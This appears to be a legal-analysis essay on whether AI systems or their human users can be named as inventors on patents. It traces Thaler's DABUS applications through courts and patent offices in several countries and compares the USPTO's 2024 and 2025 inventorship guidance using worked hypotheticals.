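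The European board focused on the transfer of the right, holding that a successor in title takes over a right that someone else had before, as an employer may take over an employee's right to an invention. Unlike an employee, DABUS never had a right to pass on.

As a fallback in the European appeal, Thaler offered to state that no person was the inventor and that he had the right to the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS. The board agreed that the duty to name an inventor arguably does not apply if no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still state where his right comes from, and owning a machine does not make anyone a successor in title. The board recognised, in the reasons that Just Patent Law reprints, that under European law some inventions may therefore qualify for a patent even though nobody has a right to them.

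Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but would have let the applications go ahead. He thought Thaler had met the Act's requirements by honestly stating who he believed had devised the inventions and on what basis he claimed them, and that the patent office had no duty to check whether his claim to them was valid. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the office does not investigate plausible statements, but held that it can reject a statement that fails in law even if every fact in it is true. The European board made the same distinction.

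Accession could also give the patent to someone other than the person using the machine. This issue did not arise in Thaler's case because he had created DABUS, owned it and ran it. The Australian judges asked who should get the patent if different people held these roles, and mentioned the machine's owner, the software's developer, the owner of the copyright in the code and the person who supplied the data. For the engineer with the battery separator, the company behind the chatbot owns the software, and it or a cloud provider owns the computers. Under accession, the coating in claim 1 would belong to one of these companies unless a contract passed it on to her. The same would be true of every other user's inventions, which most supporters of AI patents probably do not intend.

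### South Africa's patent

In 2021, South Africa issued a patent that named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. The grant, widely reported as the "first AI inventor," is weak evidence for his argument. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that South Africa only checks whether an application meets basic formal requirements, and does not examine whether the invention is new or involves an inventive step.

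The Artificial Inventor Project replies that naming the inventor is itself a formal requirement, so the South African office did check the relevant point. That is fair, but the British and European offices also stopped Thaler's applications on formal grounds, so the same kind of check produced opposite results. The grant shows that one office accepted the form as complete, but it is not a court ruling on what "inventor" means in South African law. The Federal Circuit gave it no weight because the South African office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

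### What the courts took for granted

No tribunal in the leading cases tested the premise that DABUS, and no human, formed the ideas. The USPTO did not challenge Thaler's statements, and the Federal Circuit had to accept the undisputed record. In Australia, the parties agreed that the invention was DABUS's output and that Thaler was not the inventor. In Japan, nobody disputed the machine's role. The European board saw no need to decide whether an AI system can invent without human direction. Lord Kitchin noted that the question whether DABUS had created these inventions had "never been investigated".

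The rulings therefore contain no finding that DABUS, or any other machine, has invented anything by itself. A trial on the facts could have established who chose the problems, who picked these two results from the system's output, and who turned them into claims, and might have shown that Thaler himself was the inventor.

The courts decided that an applicant cannot make up for the lack of a human inventor by naming a machine. They left open whether a person who uses an AI system can be the inventor of its output. The Federal Circuit noted that it was not dealing with inventions people make with AI assistance. Lord Kitchin wrote that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different". The European board knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself as the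 inventor.

The Australian judges held that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, which parties cannot settle by agreement. A court deciding that question might have had to consider that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in DABUS's code, and that he paid to keep the system running. According to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), Australia's High Court and the UK Supreme Court differed on whether to take Thaler's statements at face value. Lord Kitchin, in the UK case, thought it entirely proper to do so.

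This does not resolve the disagreement between the adoption and origination views. On the adoption view, Thaler might have conceived the container when he read DABUS's output, understood it and settled on it. He denied having conceived anything, so the Federal Circuit never had to consider that possibility. The engineer cannot name the chatbot as the inventor of claim 1, but *Thaler v. Vidal* does not establish whether she can name herself. Thaler has since tried naming himself. He failed in British follow-up applications and at the European Patent Office, but German and Swiss courts have been more receptive.

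### Where the applications stand

The table shows the latest known position in each jurisdiction. For cases still open, this is the position the Artificial Inventor Project reported on 6 March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Result | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refusal, final | The Federal Circuit ruled in August 2022; the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Refusal, final | Supreme Court, December 2023 |
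| European Patent Office | Refusal, final | Legal Board of Appeal, December 2021 |
| Australia | Refusal, final | Five judges reversed Beach in April 2022; the High Court declined a further appeal |
| Japan | Refusal, final | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025; Supreme Court, March 2026 |
| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | Refusal, final | Saudi Arabia had at first accepted the application |
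| South Africa | Patent with DABUS as inventor | Formal check only, 2021 |
| Germany, Switzerland | Courts overturned refusals, on the basis of a human inventor | Rulings of 2024 and 2025 |
| Canada | Refusal, appeal pending | Decision of the Commissioner of Patents |
| South Korea | Refusal, appeal pending | Seoul High Court, May 2024 |
| China | Refusal, appeal pending | Case filed in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court in 2024 |
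| New Zealand | Refusal, appeal pending | High Court, 2023; Thaler has permission to appeal |
| Brazil | Refusal, appeal pending | Decision of the patent office |
| India, Singapore | No decision yet | Awaiting first examination |

Every final appeal about naming a machine as an inventor has failed, so Thaler would need one of the pending appeals to succeed. By 2022, China's patent office had also taken the view that only natural persons can be inventors (Jones Day, *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI*, 2022).

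In Japan, the discussion has moved from the courts to the government. Okumura (2025), in *No AI Inventors*, observes that the Intellectual Property High Court placed more emphasis on legislative policy than the lower court had. According to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025), a government minister mentioned in January 2025 that policy discussions on AI-generated inventions had begun. How much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool was also under discussion. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, reports that the Cabinet Office published its Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2025 after the judgment. On 4 March 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal, which made the judgment final but did not change the statute. SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, responded by calling for a legislative solution.

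### Should anyone be able to patent such inventions?

The courts mostly declined to judge whether patents on AI-generated inventions would be good for society. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's claims about innovation and disclosure "speculative", and the British and Japanese judges left the matter to their legislatures. The courts therefore rejected his policy argument as a reason to read existing statutes differently, but their rulings do not show that his claims are false.

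The best-known advocate of patent protection for AI-generated inventions is Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who has represented Thaler in American and British courts. The Artificial Inventor Project argues that such patents would encourage people to build and use inventive AI systems, publish results they might otherwise keep secret, and turn those results into products. ThePrint reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and several colleagues supported Thaler, telling the US Supreme Court that the Federal Circuit's decision "jeopardizes billions" of dollars in investment.

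The claim about building such systems is the weakest of the three. The Australian patent office argued that a machine needs no encouragement to invent. Abbott's side can correctly answer that the people who build and run machines respond to money, but those people can also earn it by selling access to the systems. If AI makes good ideas much cheaper to find, the public also has less reason to pay twenty years of monopoly prices for each one.

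Secrecy is a more serious concern for inventions that can be used without revealing how they work. An owner could not keep the fractal container or the beacon secret after putting it on the market, because buyers could see the container's shape and measure the beacon's rhythm with a light sensor. But a company that learns from an AI system how to run a chemical process at a lower temperature can use the method secretly in its factory for decades. Refusing a patent on such an invention may well mean that the public never learns about it.

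The argument from product development is strongest in medicine. As the project points out, most of the cost of a new drug comes from the clinical trials that show it is safe and effective, and only a small part from finding the molecule. A company may be unwilling to pay for trials if competitors can copy the drug as soon as it succeeds, and this is true whether a chemist or a computer proposed the molecule. But the argument is broader than Abbott needs, since it applies equally to an old molecule with a forgotten medical use, which nobody can patent as a new compound. It supports rewarding the trials, which a legislature could do directly by keeping copies off the market for some years after a drug's approval.

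People who want AI-generated inventions to stay free for everyone to use worry most about how many there could be. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court quoted a 2016 warning from a government committee that AI can keep generating far more information than people can. If the law treated AI output like human work, the owners and developers of AI systems might come to control a vast amount of knowledge, and eventually AI might already have produced anything a human could think of. Justice Beach had rejected the related worry that applications would overwhelm the patent system, reasoning that a legal person must still file each one and so controls how many there are. That control is little reassurance if the person is a company with a large budget and good reasons to block its rivals.

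Patent law could give AI-generated inventions partial protection. The Japanese judges asked whether a patent on such an invention should provide the same protection as an ordinary one, which lasts twenty years and allows its owner to obtain court orders against infringers. A shorter or weaker right could cover some of the development costs while costing the public less. But patent offices would have to tell the two kinds of invention apart, and applicants would have a strong incentive to claim that a human made theirs.

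Present law already gives applicants an incentive to hide a machine's part in an invention and name a person as the inventor. Thaler warned the European Patent Office that others would do this if his applications failed. British law presumes that a patent applicant is entitled to the patent unless someone shows otherwise, and the European office does not check whether the named inventor is the real one. If Thaler had named himself as the inventor in 2018, neither the British nor the European office would have had an obvious reason to object.

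The European board was not convinced by this argument. It reasoned that the public has no right to know who made an invention, since inventors can ask the office to leave their names out of the publication. Applicants who want to be open about the AI system can describe its role elsewhere in the application. This answers Thaler's claim about the public's right to know, but it does not remove the temptation to hide the AI's role.

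The Japanese judges took the problem more seriously. Thaler had argued that nobody could ask the patent office to cancel a patent that falsely named a human as the inventor. Only the person entitled to the patent can request cancellation on that ground, and an AI-generated invention has no such person. The court conceded that the statute was not written with this situation in mind, but pointed out that an examiner can still refuse the application and that a company sued for infringement can still argue that the patent is invalid. Both remedies depend on someone finding out what the AI system did, and usually only the applicant knows.

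Staying silent about an AI's role is risky, especially in the United States, where the named inventor must sign a declaration and a deliberate lie can be a crime. If the law requires a person only to have set up the system and recognised a useful result, most owners can truthfully name themselves. The more human contribution the law requires, the more owners will have to choose between lying about the inventor and going without a patent.

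## How small a human contribution can be in Germany, Switzerland and Europe

The European Patent Office and courts in Germany and Switzerland require much less of an inventor than the American definition of conception does. They agree that only a human can be an inventor, but they accept that a person can qualify by influencing how the invention came about, even if an AI system did most of the work. The European Patent Office calls this a "causal contribution". An owner who can truthfully claim one can seek a patent without lying about the inventor. None of the three has said how small the contribution can be.

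### The German test

The leading ruling is the German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), also cited as X ZB 5/22, of 11 June 2024. Thaler had applied for a German patent on the fractal container, and the patent office had refused to accept DABUS as the inventor. In court he proposed four ways out:

- DABUS as inventor, "c/o" Thaler;
- no inventor at all;
- Thaler as inventor, with a sentence in the description that an AI called DABUS had created the invention;
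- Thaler as inventor, with the added words that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

The Federal Patent Court accepted only the version with the word "prompted". Thaler and the president of the patent office appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed both appeals.

The judges took their test from German case law on co-inventors. A co-inventor's contribution does not have to be inventive by itself, and the feature she supplied can already be known. Her contribution is insufficient only if it made no significant difference to the solution, or if she was following someone else's instructions. The judges concluded that when an AI system helps to find an invention, a human contribution that "significantly influenced the overall success" is enough. Germany's summary of the ruling, in WIPO's *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, uses "substantially"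 instead of "significantly".

The judges listed activities that German scholars have debated as possible forms of significant influence: making, owning or possessing the system; programming or training it in some special way; starting the search that led to the invention; and checking the results and choosing among them. They did not decide which of these are enough, because they thought a human contribution could be found in any case. They wrote that, as far as science knew, no system looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence".

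The European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), an appeal decision on the same container, summarises the German ruling as holding that the type or intensity of the contribution "was not of decisive importance". In the German ruling, the phrase only explains why the judges could leave the question open in Thaler's case, but in the summary it sounds like a rule that any contribution is enough.

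The court accepted Thaler's wording because "prompted" presents DABUS as a means he used. It called the extra words legally irrelevant and saw them as no reason to refuse the application. It rejected the sentence saying that DABUS had "created" the invention because that sentence cast doubt on the inventor named in the form. Thaler had complained that the law forces applicants to make untrue statements, but the court answered that an applicant can truthfully name a person even if he believes the AI system made the main contribution.

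The court found Thaler's statement clear and consistent, but it did not find that he was the inventor. It held that nobody can check during the application procedure whether the statement is correct.

### The Swiss ruling

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) went further in *B-2532/2024*, deciding on 26 June 2025 that Thaler was the inventor. After a public hearing, it had asked him for evidence of how DABUS arrived at the container and the beacon. Thaler and the IPI, the Swiss patent office, agreed that he had helped to supply the data and train the system, and that he had sent the results to his patent attorneys. But Thaler also maintained that DABUS had worked without anyone setting it a problem. The IPI thought this technically impossible, but did not explain what else a human must have done. The judges doubted Thaler's account but did not decide whether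 it was true.

Thaler said in his written declaration that DABUS had converted its chains of ideas into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". From this sentence the judges inferred that he had accepted the finished solutions and had recognised for himself that they deserved protection. They concluded that this, together with the data and the training, gave him enough influence to count as the inventor.

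The inference is generous, because people also send documents to a lawyer to find out whether they contain anything worth protecting, and Thaler had told other patent offices that the machine, not a person, had identified what was new.

Swiss and German scholars disagree about which person matters most for inventorship. Some favour whoever assembled the data in a special way, others the user who gave the system its task. According to the court, most favour the person who sees the output and recognises a patentable invention in it. The judges found this view understandable, because patent law is concerned with the result and also protects inventions that people make by accident. This view resembles the adoption view of conception in American law, under which a person conceives an invention by understanding a complete answer and settling on it. The judges were less receptive to the idea that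 paying for the system could be enough, because investing in research has never made anyone an inventor.

The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2532/2024* (2025) presents the outcome as a rule that an inventor must both contribute to the AI process and recognise that an invention exists. The court is more cautious in the judgment itself. It leaves the minimum contribution largely open, but considers it natural to treat someone as a co-inventor at least when she influenced the system in several relevant ways.

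In this ruling, the court only ordered the IPI to continue its examination with Thaler as the named inventor; it did not give him a patent. Naming himself had been his third choice, after naming DABUS and naming nobody. The court therefore treated him as having won one sixth of the case and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in costs.

### Thaler's five requests in Europe

Thaler filed a divisional application for the container at the European Patent Office on 20 December 2021. A divisional is a new application split off from an earlier one, and it keeps the earlier filing date. The office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected the original application the next day in J 8/20. The examiners refused the divisional in November 2024, and a technical board of appeal heard the case, T 0528/25, on 5 February 2026.

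The board started from the principle that the European Patent Convention requires a human inventor but does not exclude AI-generated inventions from protection. If no human could count as the inventor of such an invention, nobody could patent it. Developing an invention with an AI system also takes some human input or influence. The board concluded that it is possible in principle to identify a person who made a causal contribution and to regard that person as the inventor.

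That nobody could otherwise patent such an invention is not a compelling reason to conclude that someone must be able to count as its inventor, since the Legal Board had accepted in J 8/20 that some patentable inventions may belong to nobody. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that there is always some human influence.

Applicants can submit several versions of their papers in order of preference, and Thaler submitted five.

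In his main request, Thaler named himself as the inventor on the official form. He wrote in an addendum that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and identified it as new, and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". A note on the first page of the description also credited DABUS. The board could not tell whom he meant to designate. Thaler pointed out that he had left the box for additional inventors empty, but the board read the addendum as part of the form.

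In the first auxiliary request, the applicant dropped the remark about traditional criteria and wrote that he "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. On the first page he now mentioned only that the file contained information about how the invention came about. The board objected to the word "conceived", which still suggested that the machine was the inventor. The addendum still credited DABUS with spotting the container's novelty, which the board described as "the core work of an inventor".

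**Second auxiliary request.** Thaler kept this form and addendum but went back to the original description. The contradiction remained, so this version failed too.

In his third auxiliary request, Thaler left out the addendum and copied onto the European form, in German, the sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had approved. The request failed because the European form is meant for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one. The board found that the added words on that form left it unclear whether Thaler was designating the machine as well. The German form also serves applicants who are themselves the inventor, and Thaler had stated on its second page that inventor and applicant were the same person.

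In his fourth auxiliary request, Thaler finally filed the form with only his own name and crossed out the heading. The board accepted that at first sight this solved the problem, but refused to consider the request because it came too late, on 12 January 2026, more than five months after the board's preliminary opinion. At the examiners' hearing in 2024, the chairman had twice invited him to file another request, and he had declined. Thaler argued that no precedent showed applicants how to word such a designation. The board replied that he had already been told in J 8/20 that a machine's user or owner could name himself.

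The board dismissed the appeal without deciding what kind of human contribution is sufficient. *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, by the law firm CMS, concludes from the decision that applicants should clearly name a human inventor and attach no commentary that contradicts that designation.

Just Patent Law (2026) reports that another divisional application is already on file, which could let Thaler follow that advice. He would still have to overcome other objections. Before the European Patent Office (2024) refused the earlier application, its examiners had warned him that it did not explain how to make a "fractal profile" and that the shape had no technical effect compared with an earlier container.

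### Offices check the form of a designation, not its truth

The European Patent Office checks whether the application papers clearly identify a human inventor and, if the applicant is someone else, state where the applicant's right comes from. Under its rules, it does not verify whether the named person made the invention. The German office works in much the same way.

A challenge can come later, usually from a person who says she is the real inventor. In Germany she can demand that the applicant transfer the application to her and agree to correct the designation. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, *Designation of inventor*, the office can correct a designation even after its proceedings have ended. The wrongly named person must consent, and so must the applicant or patent owner if someone else makes the request. Adding a forgotten co-inventor does not require consent from the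 inventors already named. These procedures suit a colleague whom the applicant left out, but they are of little use to a competitor who believes that no human invented anything, because she cannot claim to be the inventor herself and the people she accuses would have to consent.

In Britain, Thaler's follow-up (divisional) application failed because of the same kind of contradiction as in his European papers. Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court in December 2023, he filed a form naming himself as inventor. His addendum was almost the same as the European one and referred to "this European patent application". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), the deputy judge, Michael Tappin, found the designation "obviously defective" because the accompanying papers identified DABUS as the deviser. He also held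 that Thaler had filed the application too late, almost eleven months after the law treated its parent application as withdrawn.

Thaler's lawyers argued that a person might qualify as an inventor by causing a system to generate the invention, training the system, owning it or being the first to appreciate its output. They said the law was so uncertain that Thaler could reasonably believe he was the inventor. Tappin declined to decide what contribution is enough, and he did not rely on the German and Swiss rulings because they were based on different legislation.

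Tappin allowed that Thaler's belief might have changed and judged only the papers he had filed with the last form, although IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) presents the case as one about a man who changed his story. Tappin also agreed that an applicant who did not mention the AI system would have faced no objection, and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring disclosure.

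Thaler then asked for permission to appeal, arguing that an inventor is whoever "caused something which had never been made before to be made". The High Court of England and Wales refused on 21 November 2025. Tappin, the only judge to have considered the argument in this form, could not recall hearing it at the trial and saw no real prospect that it would succeed. He left Thaler free to ask the Court of Appeal for permission. British courts have therefore not ruled fully on causal contribution.

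### An inventor in Munich and none in Washington

The battery engineer would probably count as the inventor of claim 1 in Germany. She started the search with her question, chose coating number 17 from a list of thirty and tested it. The Federal Court of Justice mentioned starting a search and selecting from its results as contributions that might be enough. In Switzerland she could also argue that she recognised the value of the result, although she had no part in training the chatbot.

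In the United States, if the chatbot's suggestion was detailed, she is the inventor only on the adoption view. On the origination view, which depends on what she worked out herself, her choice and her tests would count for little, although they help her so much in Germany.

On the origination view, the self-running laboratory's enzyme mutation has no inventor in the United States. A German court could treat the scientist who designed the laboratory and chose its task as the inventor, because that work significantly influenced the success. The night-shift technician who reads the report first has a weaker case in Germany, because the system had already succeeded by then. But she could be the inventor if Swiss courts adopted the view that the court attributes to most scholars, provided she recognised that the mutation was patentable.

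On the same facts, a person can therefore qualify as an inventor at the German and European patent offices but not before the US Federal Circuit. Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* contrasts the German ruling with "more restrictive jurisdictions". A company that files first in Germany cannot assume that the US patent office will accept its named inventor, even if its US application relies on the German filing date.

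### Does the test have a lower limit?

If every AI system needs some human preparation, and that preparation can be enough to make someone an inventor, then every AI-generated invention has a human inventor and requiring one excludes nothing. Thaler had insisted for years that he was not the inventor, but the Swiss court treated him as one on the basis of data, training and a message to his attorneys. The same court had explained that Swiss law names inventors partly to protect their honour, a purpose that fits poorly with naming someone who denies being the inventor. A German journal editorial on the Federal Court of Justice's ruling, *Wie humangeneriert muss Innovation heute (noch) sein?* (2025), takes this problem as its title, which translates as "How human-made must innovation (still) be today?"

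Defenders of the rulings can answer that an inventor is named to show who acquired the right to the patent, not to measure creativity. For that purpose, it is enough to identify the people who had most to do with the invention. Whether the invention deserves a patent depends on novelty and inventive step, regardless of the inventor's thought process. An obvious suggestion from a chatbot is therefore unpatentable, even if its user easily qualifies as the inventor. The German judges reasoned similarly. They treated inventive step as a separate question and left open whether using an AI system could count against it.

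This answer works well when only one person was involved in the invention, but it is less helpful when several were. Suppose the engineer's manager paid for the chatbot, an assistant typed in the question on her instructions, and a software company trained the model. The Swiss reasoning excludes the manager, and the German rule about instructions excludes the assistant. The software company's staff are harder to exclude. The German judges mentioned "special measures" of training, which suggests work aimed at the specific problem, but the Swiss judges gave Thaler credit for training that, by his account, covered only general knowledge. If general training counts, the people who trained a popular chatbot could claim a share in a very large number of inventions.

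The answer also depends on a person having had a real influence, and the German judges based their view of this requirement on the state of science in 2024. In a laboratory where an AI system chooses the problems and runs the tests, people may only build the system and switch it on. The Swiss judges acknowledged that human contributions become harder to identify as AI systems become more autonomous.

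## The US Patent Office's two answers on AI-assisted inventions

German and Swiss judges left open how little a person can contribute and still be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office has answered that question twice. In February 2024 it told examiners that a person who uses an AI system must make a "significant contribution" to an invention to count as its inventor. In November 2025, under a new director, it withdrew that test and told examiners to apply the ordinary test of conception. Patent lawyers disagree about whether the change helps or hurts someone like the battery engineer.

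### A test borrowed from joint inventors

The first answer, the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), carried out an executive order from President Biden. The office took its test from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.*, a 1998 Federal Circuit ruling on when a person counts as a joint inventor alongside others. The ruling sets three conditions, known as the Pannu factors:

1. She contributed significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice.
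2. Her contribution was not trivial in quality compared with the invention as a whole.
3. She did more than explain known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of them is not an inventor. The office explained that the mention of reduction to practice covers cases in which the idea becomes complete only when the experiment succeeds, not cases in which a person only tests an idea.

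Courts use these factors to decide which members of a group are inventors. The USPTO extended them to one person working with an AI system. It reasoned that this person must also contribute significantly, and must do so for every claim. It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, so examiners had to look at the person's contribution. If nobody had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to amend or cancel it, even if the other claims were sound. The office wanted patents to reward human ingenuity and not to keep others from using innovations made without it.

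Five principles explained how to apply the test:

- Using an AI system does not prevent a person from being an inventor.
- Presenting a problem to the system may not be enough, but writing a prompt that draws out a particular solution can be.
- Building what the system proposes is not enough, and recognising its output as an invention is not necessarily enough. Improving the output significantly can be, and so in some situations can a successful experiment with it.
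- A person who designs, builds or trains a system to solve a specific problem can be an inventor of what it produces.
- Owning or overseeing a system is not enough.

The third principle comes close to rejecting the adoption view, which holds that understanding and accepting a complete answer is enough. The office cited a case in which the court found that deriving another's invention and appreciating it was not conception. But other people had made that invention, so the case, like the rule against derivation, may not apply to a machine's output.

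### The toy car and the cancer drug

The office published two hypothetical cases with the 2024 guidance. In the first, Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, ask an AI system for an original design for a model car's transaxle, which combines the transmission and axle. The system returns a drawing and a description, and they agree that the design should work. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024), a set of slides for the office, explains that Ruth and Morgan are not inventors because their prompt only restates the problem. Morgan then builds the transaxle in steel, exactly as drawn. This does not make Morgan an inventor either, since steel is a common material for the purpose and following a drawing is reduction to practice.

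The result changes when they ask the system for alternatives and experiment. The system suggests a casing that splits along a horizontal plane. They lengthen the casing and move the split to its upper third, and Morgan designs a clip to hold the transmission. They are the inventors of this version, although the system made the first suggestion.

McCrackin (2024), in *P"Ai"TENTS*, describes two further variants. In the first, Morgan asks the AI system how to manufacture the new design, and it suggests milling the casing from aluminium. Ruth and Morgan are also the inventors of a claim to the aluminium version, because that claim includes everything they designed themselves. In the second, Maverick, the engineer who led the training of the AI system, is not an inventor. He trained it on documents from many fields and did not know of any problem with transaxles.

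The USPTO's second case, *Example 2*, concerns a drug for prostate cancer. Marisa, a professor, wants a compound that binds to a mutated protein but not to the normal version. Her colleague Raghu runs about 20,000 known compounds through an AI model that predicts how strongly each will bind. Marisa picks the top six, and her postdoctoral researcher Naz makes and tests them. The best one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects, so Marisa and Naz work out a change to its structure.

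Marisa and Naz are the inventors of the modified compound and of the method of finding and making such a drug. Raghu is not an inventor, even though the method claim includes the step of feeding data to the model. He used only ordinary skill to put the data into the required format and sort the results, so he fails the second Pannu factor. Lauren trained the model on earlier experiments, but she is excluded because, like Maverick, she did not have this problem in mind.

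In an alternative version, Raghu builds a new AI system that redesigns compounds to be safer and more effective in the body. Marisa chooses five properties and the desired range for each. The system produces a new molecule, which Marisa makes and tests. The office named both as inventors because they had built the system for this specific problem. This was the most generous result in the examples, because US courts expect an inventor to have the molecule's structure in mind, and here the structure came from the system.

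According to IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024), it could be hard to distinguish a system built for a specific problem from one built for a general purpose, and ownership disputes were likely to follow. The examples at least excluded people who train a general-purpose model, whereas the Swiss court later gave Thaler credit for general training. IPKat also expected almost any valuable AI-assisted invention to involve a significant human contribution. If so, the 2024 test would have stopped few applicants.

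### The argument for withdrawing the test

On 26 November 2025, the office rescinded all of the 2024 guidance. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* (2025) contrasts the approaches of former director Kathi Vidal and her successor, John Squires. The USPTO linked the change to a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies. The new guidance fills two pages of the *Federal Register*, compared with nine for the old. It contains no worked examples, and Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) confirms that the office also withdrew the old ones.

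The USPTO gave a short argument for dropping the Pannu factors:

1. The factors determine which of several people are joint inventors.
2. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a joint inventor.
3. When one person works with an AI system, there is therefore no question of joint inventorship to decide.
4. The only question is whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test.

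The argument exposes a real weakness in the 2024 approach, which treated AI as an "unnamed joint inventor", in the words of Foley's *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*. *USPTO Issues New Guidance On AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* (Osha, 2025) makes a similar criticism. The Pannu factors presuppose at least one other human who also made a significant contribution, and a person working alone with AI has no such collaborator.

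But ruling out a second inventor does not establish that the person who used the AI is an inventor. Osha points out that *Thaler v. Vidal* settled only who can be named on a patent, not whether an AI system can make a contribution that would amount to inventorship if a human had made it. Whether the person qualifies therefore depends on the fourth step, where the USPTO mostly repeated the definition of conception from the case law. A person must have "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature listed in the claim.

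### An AI system as a laboratory tool

The USPTO compared AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases. It also wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas", which a microscope or centrifuge cannot do. The comparison suits a program that calculates how hot a battery will get, but it fits less well when a chatbot names the coating that solves the engineer's problem.

A research database seems closer to a chatbot because it can contain a complete solution, but somebody has already disclosed that solution. A chatbot can produce a new one, so the comparison does not show whether the chatbot's user is the inventor.

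The office described AI systems as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention". This assumes that a human conceived it, which is the point in dispute. Platt, in *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, calls such statements "truisms" and complains that the office offered little to replace the Pannu factors.

Goldstein and Holman (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, go further and call the comparison a legal fiction. They argue that AI systems already invent or co-invent drugs and that the office is trying to avoid that reality. They want the law to let owners apply for patents without naming an inventor, so that applicants would not have to exaggerate a person's role. *Thaler v. Vidal* and the current statute prevent this.

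When several people use an AI system together, the Pannu factors still determine which of them are joint inventors. A literal reading could favour teams, because two engineers might each make a significant contribution while a chatbot supplied the rest, whereas an engineer working alone must have the complete idea. It makes more sense to require that the two engineers have the complete idea between them before deciding who is a joint inventor, but the office did not address this situation.

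### What examiners check

Examiners presume that the people named in an application are its real inventors. The presumption is older than both documents, but in 2024 the USPTO added warnings. It told examiners to carefully evaluate any evidence that a named person had not contributed enough, and reminded them that they could demand information from the applicant. It suggested that patent attorneys ask clients whether and how they had used AI. It said applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship, but had to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution.

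The 2025 guidance has none of these passages. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* concludes that examiners should not look harder at an application merely because AI was involved. Platt expects the office to handle questions of inventorship "basically by ignoring them". Applicants still have a duty of candour, because it comes from regulations that the 2024 guidance only restated. In practice, an examiner who receives the battery engineer's application with only her name on it has no reason to ask about the chatbot.

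If an applicant names a machine as an inventor, US Patent Office examiners must reject every claim in the application, including any that a human conceived alone.

The USPTO applies the same approach to design patents, which protect the ornamental appearance of a product. A designer who asks an image generator for a lamp and accepts the first picture raises the same question as an engineer who accepts a coating. For plant patents, the office has ruled out the adoption view, because recognising a unique new variety is not enough to make someone its inventor, with or without AI.

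A US application can rely on the filing date of an earlier foreign application only if the two share at least one inventor who is a natural person. If the foreign application names a machine as the sole inventor, the office will not accept the earlier date. If it names a machine and a person, the applicant must list only the person on the US application. The 2024 guidance contained essentially the same rule.

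Rich and Borella (2025) warn that applicants who named no human inventor will in effect lose their earlier filing date, so anything published in the meantime can count against them. The wording that the German Federal Court of Justice approved for Thaler avoids this problem because it names him as the inventor.

### Did the bar go down or up?

Several commentators think the 2025 guidance made it easier to qualify as an inventor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes that inventors can now use AI extensively without considering how much they relied on it, or whether their prompts described a general problem or steered the system towards a particular solution. Carlton Fields' *USPTO’s AI Inventorship Guidance Charts New Path Forward for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that using AI in research "may no longer pose a threat to patentability". IP Finance Blog's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on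 AI Assisted Inventions* also predicts that more AI-assisted inventions will be patentable, although its author had found the Pannu test helpful.

The wording partly supports them. A person can possess knowledge of a coating whether she worked it out or read about it on a screen. The office has also withdrawn its statement that someone who merely recognises a good output is not necessarily an inventor.

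Others read the return to conception as a demanding standard. Baker Botts' *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to "ensure that at least one human conceived each claimed limitation". *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls the change a significant policy shift that bases inventorship solely on human conception. On this reading, the 2024 test was easier to meet because a person could supply a significant part of the idea and leave the rest to the AI, whereas now the person must have conceived all of it.

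Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) takes a middle position, under which a human must contribute intellectually to at least one element of a claim, beyond operating an AI tool or accepting its output. This resembles the origination view, which requires the inventor to have worked out some part of the invention herself. Cooley's position is a reasonable reading of the case law, but the 2025 guidance does not state that accepting an AI system's output is insufficient.

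The engineer's three claims show how much the choice matters. The table covers the case where the chatbot described the coating in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it.

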